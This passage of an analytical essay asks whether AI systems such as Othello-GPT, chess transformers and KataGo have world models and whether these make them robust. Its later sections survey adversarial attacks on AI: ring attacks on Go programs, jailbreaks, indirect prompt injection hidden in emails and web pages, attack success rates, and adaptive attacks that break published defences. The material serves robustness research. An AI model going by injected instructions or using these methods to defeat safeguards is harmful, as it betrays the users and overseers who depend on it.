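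The probes also used different labels. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, while the successful linear interventions used "mine" and "yours". The choice matters a great deal in Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe for black and white discs is less accurate than a baseline that tracks where players placed discs but ignores later colour changes. The labels probably matter less in chess, where pieces never change colour, and they can't explain why joint probes with almost perfect accuracy didn't make the models safer.

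Finally, Karvonen's models read games one character at a time, whereas the newer ones read the starting and destination squares as whole symbols. Another effect of his edits supports a causal role for the encoded board. After he deleted a piece from the larger model's encoded board, the share of its moves that were legal on the real board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because it moved other pieces onto the square that was now empty in its encoding.

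Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the encoded board in any of their models, so "no causal role" is too strong a conclusion from their evidence. They do give good support to the narrower claim that a model can learn to report the board perfectly without using that information to avoid illegal moves. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar separation in language models, for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. Switching off the parts that contributed only to a probe's reading made the probe's score collapse but hardly changed the model's behaviour.

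The earlier interventions have limits too. Chawla and colleagues note that editing every layer, as researchers often do, has the strongest effect but may be excessive. Such an edit shows that the model can follow a board imposed on it, but not that it relies on its own encoded board in every position. A more direct test would take positions where the model is about to make an illegal move, correct any errors in the board encoded in its middle layers, and check whether the illegal move disappears.

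The types of error suggest that such corrections would often not be enough. Moving a piece from an empty square, or moving an opponent's piece, clearly shows that the model has encoded the board incorrectly. But in all the models, the most common errors included choosing a piece that had no legal move and breaking finer rules, for example by jumping over other pieces. These errors can come from an incorrect board or from poor knowledge of the rules, and the illegal-move oracle caused rule-related errors more often than the other attacks did. The models trained on random games had the most trouble with the king, which may not move to any square that an enemy piece attacks. A model could encode every piece correctly and still move its king into the path of a distant bishop.

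## Do these failures show that there was no world model?

Many people take failures like these as proof that a system never had a world model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system with a world model would handle every state that the rules of its domain allow.
2. These systems fail in some of those states.
3. Therefore they have no world model.

The experiments on Go and chess show that the AI systems fail in some legal states. This would rule out a world model only if a world model had to handle every legal state, and that premise is the weak point of the argument.

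In a mid-2025 essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar argument about chatbots that play chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but tried to make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, an OpenAI model of the time, to make illegal moves after only four and six moves. Marcus concludes that such systems never form a proper model of the board and the rules. In his view, they play openings well because they have seen those moves many times, and get lost later because nearly every position is new.

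*Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, summarised the Manhattan study as showing that even the best language models "don't form a true model of the world", although one version of Othello-GPT passed the study's tests almost perfectly. In July 2026, jonathan's blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* made the same argument about newer models.

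KataGo is a clear counterexample. Its search stores the exact board and applies the exact rules, which is what Marcus counts as a world model in ordinary chess software, yet it still loses ring-shaped groups of stones. In those games it misjudges who is winning. Marcus's *David beats Go-liath* is more cautious about Go, and treats Pelrine's wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they know to new circumstances.

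An illegal move is better evidence that a system's model of the board or the rules is faulty, but it still doesn't show that the system had no model. Karvonen's chess transformer almost always made legal moves, even in games that no longer matched any in its training data, so it can't have been relying only on memorised openings. Reliance on memorised openings might explain o3's mistakes, but nobody outside OpenAI could examine its activations to find out.

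### How much failure is too much?

If a single failure ruled out a world model, almost nothing would have one. Ordinary code can generate the legal moves in chess without error, but no program can correctly judge every position in Go, and no person or animal has a flawless model of its surroundings. One of Marcus's own examples of a world model is that of an ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of its position as it wanders. Someone can make the ant walk to the wrong place just by picking it up and putting it down elsewhere.

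This standard also fails to distinguish a transformer that makes one illegal move in 5,000 from an untrained network that moves at random, since neither would have a world model of chess. Marcus himself allows world models to be incomplete and inaccurate, as long as they are stable and trustworthy. But stability and trustworthiness come in degrees, so a few illegal moves can't show that there is no world model.

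The opposite mistake is to deny that any failure could be evidence against a world model. Someone could then claim that an untrained network knows chess perfectly but has trouble expressing it, and no experiment could prove them wrong.

Millière and Buckner discuss a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker manages to do with that knowledge. A person who muddles a long sentence may know the grammar but have run out of working memory. Sceptics often use the distinction to argue that a language model's good answers don't prove competence. Millière and Buckner point out that some errors may not prove a lack of competence either. They add that anyone who blames a performance limit needs independent evidence for it, because otherwise people can use the same excuse to protect any theory from refutation.

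One way to get such evidence is to remove the supposed limit and see whether the error disappears. More search mostly protects KataGo from the gift attack, so much of that weakness comes from too little search. But the undefended KataGo lost most of its games to the ring attack even with ten million visits. Too little search is a poor explanation for a mistake that a novice could avoid, so the cause must lie largely in what the network has learned.

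### A model that is right only in places

A system can also have a model that is correct for some states and wrong for others. Saying so is informative only if someone can describe where the model stops working without just listing its successes and failures. Researchers can do this for KataGo, at least roughly. They can close a ring by swapping two stones, predict that KataGo's estimate will become wrong, and check. The Manhattan model trained on shortest paths has a similar boundary. It gives good directions until a detour takes it off the kind of route it learned from.

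A model may also be right about the present and wrong about what happens next. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) proposes an exact test for systems that compress what they observe into an internal state and predict how that state will change. Let h be the function that encodes a state s, f the real effect of an action a, and f̂ the system's prediction of that effect. One condition for a faithful model is

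h(f(s, a)) = f̂(h(s), a).

In words, taking the action and then encoding the result should give the same internal state as encoding first and then predicting the action's effect. The paper tests this on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. In one set-up, probes recovered the true state perfectly even as the system's predictions and reward got worse. In another, the predictions became inaccurate while the probes stayed accurate and the reward could stay high. So neither accurate probes nor good performance rules out a bad model of the dynamics.

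### A patchwork of rules

The rules found in Othello-GPT suggest a different kind of imperfect model, one made of many local rules that usually agree. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training often produces something like this, which it calls a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The paper compares it to badly organised software, in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files with slight differences.

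Their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture. A network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the image. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used standard training to make another network draw exactly the same skull. The bred network was well organised inside, while the trained one was much more disorganised. Changing the bred network's weights could vary meaningful aspects of the picture.

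The two networks give the same output for every pixel, so an adversary that could only choose inputs would find no difference between them. A messy representation is therefore not a weakness in itself. Kumar and colleagues expect it to do harm where training examples are sparse, because the network may fail to apply a principle there that it uses elsewhere. That fits KataGo's failure with rings well, but nobody has tested the idea on KataGo, and they present it as a hypothesis based on a toy problem. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data but behave differently when someone intervenes on them.

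A patchwork would explain why what KataGo learns about one kind of ring doesn't carry over smoothly to others. If the network judges different kinds of ring with different mechanisms, correcting one mechanism may leave the others unchanged.

### A good model that the system doesn't consult

In other cases, the right information is present but doesn't determine the decision. The clearest example is Leela's "forgotten puzzles", where its policy network chooses the wrong move even though its value network almost always rates the right one higher. The nearly perpendicular probe gradients in chess transformers are weaker evidence of the same problem, because they come only from the last layer.

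Behaviour alone can't show whether a system lacks a world model or has one but doesn't use it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes this problem in language models that read simple instructions. Probes had suggested that these models track how each step changes the situation, but tests of their predictions gave weaker evidence of this. The author concluded that the models were "either not capturing the world state or not using it".

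The same question arises for robots and other agents that plan with a learned model. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers trained a decoder to turn an agent's predicted future states into images. The images closely matched what actually happened, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the agent still often failed at its task. The researchers suspect that the fault lies more in its planning than in its predictions. That is reasonable, though a nearly identical image could still be wrong about a small detail that the task depends on.

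Under Millière and Buckner's conditions, a pattern of activations represents something only if it influences behaviour in a suitable way, which limits this defence. An encoding of the board that a network never uses would fail that condition, however accurately a probe could read it. An "unused" world model therefore has to be one that the system uses in other positions but not in this one, as with Leela.

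### Did KataGo miss a natural concept?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some concepts divide up the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* counts KataGo as evidence against it. Go has simple rules and few concepts, and liberties are among the most basic. The author had been certain that a strong Go program would learn the concept of liberties robustly, but KataGo seems to have learned something slightly different that works in nearly every game.

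One reader made the objection more precise by arguing that, if the hypothesis is right, learners should move toward a natural concept and away from similar but faulty ones. If a learner can just as easily settle on a faulty version, it is hard to see what makes the correct one natural.

Wu replied that two simple concepts fit the data almost equally well: the set of empty points next to a group, and the running total that goes wrong on rings. The set is mathematically more elegant, but the running total is easier to compute. Since ordinary games rarely distinguish the two, a small difference in how easy they are to learn can determine which one a network learns.

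This reply makes KataGo's mistake less surprising, but accepting it means giving up the strongest form of the hypothesis. If Wu is right, the concept a learner finds depends on its design and training data, so not every capable learner will find the same one. A weaker version could still be true, in which learners converge once they have enough capacity and enough examples that distinguish the candidate concepts. KataGo's ring training is a partial test of this, and so far the network has improved without reaching a concept that works on every ring. The whole exchange relies on Wu's account of what KataGo learned, which nobody has confirmed.

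Another reader drew nearly the opposite lesson. People can describe the plan the adversary learned in terms of live groups and capturing races, so perhaps two very different learners had found the same natural concepts. This is modest evidence for the idea, because the adversary might instead have won with odd moves that no human could make sense of. But people may also have noticed this attack because it was easy to describe.

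The essay's author also wondered whether KataGo had one or two bugs that more training could remove, or "a huge field of miscalibrations" that would always allow a new attack. Later results fall between the two. All nine adversaries in the repeated attacks used rings, which suggests one persistent misunderstanding with many variants, but the gift attack exploited an unrelated mistake.

### What would count as understanding?

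Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no question with three levels of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding.** The model recognises different descriptions of a thing as being about the same thing.
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** It connects concepts into facts and can update them as the world changes.
- **Principled understanding.** It has found a rule that generates the facts, so it no longer has to memorise them.

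Othello-GPT is their main example of the second level. Besides the successful probes and interventions, they cite how the network arranges its information. When they reduced the directions found by linear probes to two dimensions, neighbouring squares lay next to each other, and rows and columns formed a rough grid. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the network uses this arrangement, and that an earlier analysis found a weaker version of it even in random data.

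Their example of the third level is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. At first it memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it was turning each number into an angle and adding the angles, so totals above 113 wrapped round automatically.

So a network can learn a general rule instead of a collection of cases. But there are only 12,769 possible sums of this kind, and training would have heavily penalized a shortcut that failed on many of them. KataGo's way of judging groups almost never hurt its results in training.

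Even when a model has learned the right rule, other mechanisms may override it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from sound general methods to shallow associations. Some models, for example, contain a mechanism that checks whether an argument is logically valid. They are still less likely to accept a valid argument that begins "All apples are vegetations" than one with the same form and sensible premises, because associations with the content outweigh the logical check.

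On this account, a failure shows that the wrong mechanism produced the answer in that case, but the model may still contain the right one. By the same reasoning, finding the right mechanism inside a model doesn't guarantee that it will produce the next answer. Beckmann and Queloz think people deserve more trust than models because people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers all the cases.

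### People have world models and fall for illusions

If a world model had to handle every possible input, humans wouldn't have one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions, and people still see a difference after measuring the lines. Small changes to a photograph that are designed to fool neural networks can also shift people's answers about what it shows, especially if they see it for only a fraction of a second. Few people would conclude from these errors that humans have no model of space or everyday objects.

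Visual illusions resemble KataGo's mistake about rings in some respects. Illusions seem to arise when the visual system applies a method that usually works to an arrangement where it doesn't, and Wu explains KataGo's mistake the same way. Both errors are systematic and come with no feeling or signal of doubt.

But a person who distrusts their eyes can measure with a ruler, which the illusion doesn't affect. KataGo's nearest equivalent is its search, which relies on the same network that made the mistake.

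It is also hard to compare how vulnerable people and programs are, because nobody can train an adversary against a particular person the way researchers did against KataGo.

Human Go players and KataGo differ most in how they recover. A player who has lost a ring this way usually needs only a few examples to learn the trick, and can then recognise it when the ring is larger or has a different group inside. The player already knew that a group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and only had to remember to count them. KataGo seems to need new examples for each kind of ring. Many months of further training on ring positions didn't remove its weakness, so its fixed weights don't fully explain the difference.

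## Does a better world model make a system harder to beat?

KataGo has an exact model of the rules of Go and still loses to a weak opponent. Researchers have proved versions of the claim that a system needs a good world model to be robust, but a good world model is enough for robustness only under conditions that real systems rarely meet. Similarly, a taxi driver must know the streets to reach any address despite any road closure, but can know them and still choose a bad route.

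### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to make good decisions after its surroundings change. They describe the surroundings with a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. A distribution shift is a change to some of these variables, such as when a drug cures some of the patients on a hospital ward. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret, δ, is how much less it gains on average than the best possible policy would.

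By the theorem, if an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large family, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its surroundings. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and that carrying one needlessly is as bad as getting wet. It normally rains on an unknown share p of days. Researchers leave a fraction q of days alone and make it rain on the rest, so the chance of rain becomes qp + (1 − q). An optimal agent stops carrying the umbrella when this chance falls below one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.2. Researchers can therefore work out the normal chance of rain from the agent's decisions, without looking inside it.

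An agent with some regret may switch at a slightly wrong value of q, which makes the estimate of p slightly wrong too. The reconstruction can also miss causal links whose effects are about as small as the regret. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables each. Even when the agent's regret could reach 30% of the difference between its two options, the method correctly identified which variable affected the other about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

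The theorem requires low regret under shifts to every variable in the environment, which is a demanding condition. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect those variables, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A move in Go changes the position, so the theorem doesn't cover board games, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such cases.

### What a general agent must have learned

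Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that do change their environment, over many steps. Here a world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem applies to an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n sub-goals. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The estimate P̂ that researchers can recover from its choices then satisfies

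|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The recovery method estimates the probability that an action leads to a particular state. Researchers give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can try the action n times and reach the state either at most k times or more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options, and researchers repeat the test with different values of k. If n is 100 and the agent switches from one option to the other when k is around 30, the probability is about 0.3.

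The bound tightens as the agent handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

Even a capable agent can be wrong about rare events. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075 for an event with a probability of 50% and about 0.015 for one with a probability of 1%. The second bound is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate could be zero. By the same formula, ruling out an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event would take goals with more than two million sub-goals.

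An adversary can exploit this by making rare events common. To one player, the opponent's replies are part of the environment, and the theorem assumes that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions against one opponent and still have a badly wrong model of another.

Other assumptions also exclude the systems in the earlier sections. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which is impossible in chess because pawns never move backwards. The agent must also pursue a wide range of goals, but KataGo pursues only winning. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

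Their experiment is more directly relevant to adversaries. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and averaged regret over many goals instead of requiring it to be low for each one. However long they trained the agents, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still had a low average error. So, at least in a tiny environment, an agent can have a model that is good on average and still fail completely at particular tasks.

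Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version of the theorem that requires only low average regret. This version also covers agents that choose randomly, and he proved related results for agents that see only part of their environment. The weaker condition makes the theorem apply to more agents, including some that fail badly at a few goals. An agent that is perfect at 99% of goals and fails completely at the rest has an average regret of 1%. Nayebi adds that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test. Self-play almost never tested whether KataGo could distinguish a safe ring from a doomed one.

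### When a good model is enough

Richens and Everitt also proved a partial converse. If every probability in a causal model is accurate to within a small error ε, an agent can use the model to compute decisions whose regret is at most proportional to ε under any shift. They count adversarial changes to a system's input among the possible shifts. So in this setting, a better world model allows better decisions against an adversary.

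But the system still has to compute those decisions. KataGo's model of the rules has no error, so ε is zero, yet no computer can follow every line of play to the end. KataGo relies instead on its value network, which evaluates rings incorrectly. The theorem also requires the error to be small for every probability in the model, and testing a system on ordinary games can't establish that. When rare events matter, the regret can be many times larger than ε, because the proof involves dividing by their probabilities. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, whereas a game-playing program has to infer its opponent's plan from the moves.

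The theorem concerns a single decision, but small errors can add up over many decisions. Suppose a robot can cross a bridge or take a slower route, and each crossing has a 1% chance of ending in a fall. The robot's model puts that chance at zero and is otherwise perfect, so no probability in it is off by more than 0.01. The robot always takes the bridge. If it crosses once, its chance of falling is only 1%. If an adversary can make it cross 300 times, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

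### Board games and street maps

Few studies measure both the quality of a system's world model and its robustness, and those that do usually change something else at the same time. The table lists the closest comparisons. In each pair, the system with the better world model comes second.

| Systems compared | Quality of the model | Robustness | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan models trained on shortest paths, then on random walks | Real differences between states that the model detects: 20%, then 100% | Valid routes: 8% with a tenth of directions replaced, then 74% with three-quarters replaced | Random walks cover many more situations |
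| Othello-GPT trained on championship games, then on random games | Same continuations accepted after reaching the same state: 0%, then 98% | Games without an illegal move: about 67% with 1% of moves replaced, then 97% with half replaced | Many more games |
| Chess transformers trained on 500,000 random games, then on ten million | Illegal moves in ordinary games: at least 3.3%, then 0.14% | Strongest attack succeeds in 99.6% of games, then 97.2% | 20 times as much training |
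| Chess transformers without, then with, training to report the board | Squares read correctly: 95.5%, then nearly 100% | Strongest attack succeeds in 97.2% of games, then 97.6% | Only the added objective |
| KataGo before, then after, training on rings | Much better judgement of familiar rings | Adversary wins 97% of games, then 75% | Further ordinary training and a different adversary |

The Manhattan and Othello results are consistent with a better world model making a system more robust, but the change in training data may have produced both improvements separately. A network trained on wandering routes has seen many examples of how to continue from an unusual place, which could help it after a detour even if its overall map were poor. One of the later Manhattan models handled most detours despite doing badly on the test of whether it treats identical states alike, which supports this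 explanation.

For chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports that larger datasets reliably made models more robust. How much they helped depended on the opponent. Increasing the number of random games from 500,000 to ten million cut the rate of illegal moves in ordinary play at least 23-fold. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, the share of games in which the model failed fell from 95% to 67%. Against the strongest attack, that share hardly changed. All the models had the same size and design, so size can't explain the improvement. But each model went through its dataset three times, so more data also meant more training.

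Training models to report the board is a cleaner test because the training games stayed the same. It made no useful difference when games began from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that its effect is negligible, but their results from unfamiliar positions are somewhat more favourable. After 60 random moves, the strongest attack succeeded in 86% of games against the standard model trained on human games, and in 80% against the version that also learned to report the board. The model's failure rate against random moves fell from 50% to 34%, and the other three opponents also succeeded less often. With 1,000 games per test, these differences are too large to be chance variation between games, but they could reflect chance differences between training runs, since there was only one model of each kind.

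More search also helps against the original ring adversary in Go and makes Leela's chess evaluations more consistent, with diminishing returns in both cases. The network and the rules stayed the same, so search improved how each program used its learned model without changing the model itself.

The Go result probably overstates how much search helps, because the adversary had never trained against a KataGo that searched so deeply. The chess result concerns only inconsistency, and nobody has shown that an opponent could turn those inconsistencies into wins.

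The small Go networks that Tseng and colleagues trained became easier to beat with rings as they got stronger, so strength in ordinary play is a poor measure of robustness.

### Larger language models

Language models allow comparisons across many more systems, but the studies below looked at a model's size, general ability or reasoning time rather than its world model. All three can affect robustness in ways that don't involve the world model. Most of the studies report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the model to produce a wrong or forbidden output.

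*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested two families of models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, a model had to classify a text. To separate a lack of robustness from a lack of ability, the researchers counted an attack only if the model had classified the original text correctly.

Increasing a model's size alone didn't reliably make it harder to attack. When models from one family judged whether film reviews were positive, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made attacks more successful. Even the smallest model had classified at least 98% of the spam examples correctly before the attack, so ordinary accuracy didn't predict how vulnerable the models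 were.

Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked each model and trained it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones but more total computation.

Attackers still had the advantage, because the attack success rate rose at every model size studied when both sides doubled their computation. The advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues. Larger models also kept more of their protection when the attack changed slightly, but no model kept much when it changed a lot, which resembles KataGo's difficulty with new kinds of ring.

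Studies from 2026 disagree about size, partly because they measure different things:

- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, some of which an attacker has altered. Models with less than 70% accuracy on unaltered examples had almost no robustness. Above that level, robustness generally increased with capacity, though one model with 1.3 billion parameters was less robust than a relative with 590 million.
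- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which score other models' answers. The one with three billion parameters was generally more robust than those with one billion and eight billion.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), from October, found that larger models tended to be safer, but the sample of seven was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.12). Two models of similar size differed greatly, with attack success rates of 18% for one with eight billion parameters and 62% for one with seven billion.

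*Bigger Is Safer* gives the strongest support for the idea that size helps. Part of its result is that a model must be able to do a task before it can do it robustly. It doesn't follow that a model with good ordinary performance will be robust.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people in a competition to mislead AI agents through material such as emails and web pages. All 13 models failed at least sometimes. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Robustness was only weakly correlated with capability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself highly capable.

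A 17-fold difference between two capable models suggests that something other than general ability matters a great deal, most likely how each company trains its models to resist attacks. The competition can't isolate the effect of that training, because the models differ in many other ways and participants chose which ones to attack. The models also date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports little or no consistent link between capability and robustness in an earlier competition.

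### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and reasoning for longer is roughly comparable to searching deeper. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models varying amounts of time to reason while attackers tried to mislead them. The researchers didn't train the models against these attacks or tell the models what form an attack would take.

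When the correct behaviour was unambiguous, as in arithmetic, more reasoning usually made attacks less successful, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. There were exceptions, and in some of them a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

Reasoning was less reliable when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could often find a version of a forbidden request that didn't clearly break the policy, and more reasoning time didn't settle whether it did. Go doesn't have this problem, because its rules always determine who has won. Zaremba and colleagues say that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to unfamiliar cases, but that the model must already have the rule and be able to distinguish its instructions from other text.

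*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), by Tong Wu, Chong Xiang and colleagues, found similar gains from more reasoning in smaller open models, but more reasoning consistently made models less robust when attackers could see the intermediate steps. In the 2025 competition, reasoning made one model slightly more robust and made almost no difference to others.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) may explain part of this variation. It reports that extra computation improves robustness more in models that are already robust. The Go results show the same pattern, since KataGo gained much more from deep search after training against ring attacks.

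### Isolating the world model's contribution

To isolate the effect of a better world model, researchers would have to improve it while keeping data, size and search the same. Chess transformers suit this experiment because they are small and the rules of chess define exactly which moves are illegal. Balogh and Jelasity have already trained 24 of them.

The experiment would use pairs of models with the same design and the same amount of training on the same games in the same order. One model in each pair would also learn to predict, from its middle layers, the current board and how each legal move would change it. The other would learn an extra task of similar size with little bearing on the board, such as counting how often each symbol has appeared. Without this control, any benefit might come from having more to learn.

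Before attacking the models, researchers would check that the board training had worked. They would test how well each model predicts the next board in unfamiliar but legal positions, and edit its internal encoding of the board to check that its moves depend on that encoding. The existing study made no such edits, so its models may have learned to report the board without using it to choose moves.

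The researchers would repeat the comparison with small and large datasets, small and large models, and with and without search. Search needs no extra training, so each of the two tasks would require four kinds of model, one for each combination of dataset size and model size. Five independent training runs of each would mean 40 models in total. The search would have to use each model's own predictions of future boards. If it used the exact rules, it could reject illegal moves, and the model's knowledge of the rules would no longer matter.

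Every model would then face a new adversary built specifically to beat it, and all the adversaries would have the same computing budget. The test would compare how much computation each adversary needs to reach a given success rate. If adversaries consistently need more computation against models with better board knowledge, a better world model makes a system harder to beat. The benefit might appear only when the models use search, which would mean that a system needs time to use its board knowledge.

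Finally, researchers would correct errors in the boards the models encode during attacked games and introduce errors into those from other games. If neither change affects how often the models make illegal moves, any benefit of the extra training must have come from something other than more accurate encoded boards.

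## What does this mean for trusting capable AI systems?

People often assume they can rely on a system wherever it understands its domain. That is reasonable when nobody gains from the system's mistakes, because the situations it meets will then resemble those in its tests, and it will make mistakes at about the same rate. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo runs little risk from its weakness with rings of stones, because large rings in danger rarely arise in those games.

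When someone does gain from mistakes, the user also has to ask who can query the system, how often they can try, whether its developers update it, and how much harm a single failure does. The first three answers favor KataGo's attackers, because anyone can download it and play millions of games against a private copy, and a released network never changes. But a failure only loses a game of Go. An AI agent that handles a company's email may differ from KataGo in all four respects, so we can't assume the attack rates from Go apply to it.

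### Is Go an easy case or a hard one?

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so if their attack succeeded, many other systems would probably be vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues also consider Go a favourable domain for robustness, for several reasons. Go programs are far stronger than any human, whereas the language models of 2024 struggled to outperform people. An opponent in Go has at most a few hundred legal moves, but an attacker can write almost anything in an email. Self-play trains a Go program against an opponent from the start.

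A Go program doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games to be robust, because the move that defeats an adversary is simply a good move. An email assistant, by contrast, would be safest if it ignored every instruction in incoming mail, but then it couldn't reschedule a meeting when a colleague asked. Tseng and colleagues conclude that if robustness is out of reach in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

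This is a good argument about how hard it is to train a robust network, but a weaker one about how often a deployed system will fail, because the attacks on Go programs also depended on how the programs were run. Their weights were fixed, nobody watched for suspicious games, and KataGo had to respond to every move. A company can patch its system, look for repeated attempts, and let the system refuse a request or refer it to a person. Wang and colleagues say Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they point out that developers commonly deploy models with fixed weights.

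Go therefore makes the network's task easier but makes the network harder to defend. Testing is needed to find out whether patching, monitoring and refusal make up for the added difficulty of domains harder than Go.

### Attack rates for current models

Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of attack on language models. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an agent will read while it works for someone else. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get help the model should refuse.

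The table draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of its own model. It also uses two VentureBeat articles about earlier Claude models, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Fixed set of injections | Attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 1.0% with 15 |
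| Claude Opus 5 | Same set | 0.4% with one attempt, 4.8% with 15 |
| Other companies' models | Same set | With 15 attempts, 9.2% for the most robust and 24% to 53% for most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injections by an adaptive attacker, in coding | 7.03% per attempt, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injections while the model operates a graphical interface | 17.8% with one attempt; 78.6% with 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
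| GPT-5.6 Sol | Injections in material that agents process | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for help with cyberattacks | Refuses 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The tests differ too much to rank all these models against each other. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's injection figures measure successful attempts in a test environment, not the chance of a breach in actual use.

How well an AI system resists attack depends as much on the setting as on the model. In a restricted coding environment, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable in a web browser than in coding. A model therefore has no single level of robustness, even against one kind of attack.

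### Patching and fixed tests

Newer models resist known attacks better. The attack success rate with 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The refusal rate of OpenAI's models rose by more than 30 percentage points in one generation. These gains are larger than those KataGo's developers achieved against newly trained adversaries in 17 months, although the tests aren't equivalent.

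One reason is that the injection test behind the first three rows of the table uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks. The security company Gray Swan selected them from competitions in which people attacked earlier models. Anthropic reports results only for models that those competitions didn't target, because people often tailored their attacks to the models they targeted, which makes those models look worse. So the 1.0% figure measures how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks that people developed against other models. The original ring adversary also stopped winning against newer KataGo networks until researchers resumed its training.

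*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed test can make a defence look much safer than it is. The researchers examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computation, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Against two defences that relied on marking or repeating the trusted instructions in the prompt, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%.

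Nasr and colleagues tested these research defences, which date from 2025 or earlier, one at a time, whereas companies now combine several. They also gave attackers a generous budget to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Their 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real attackers succeed, but it does show that a low failure rate on old attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

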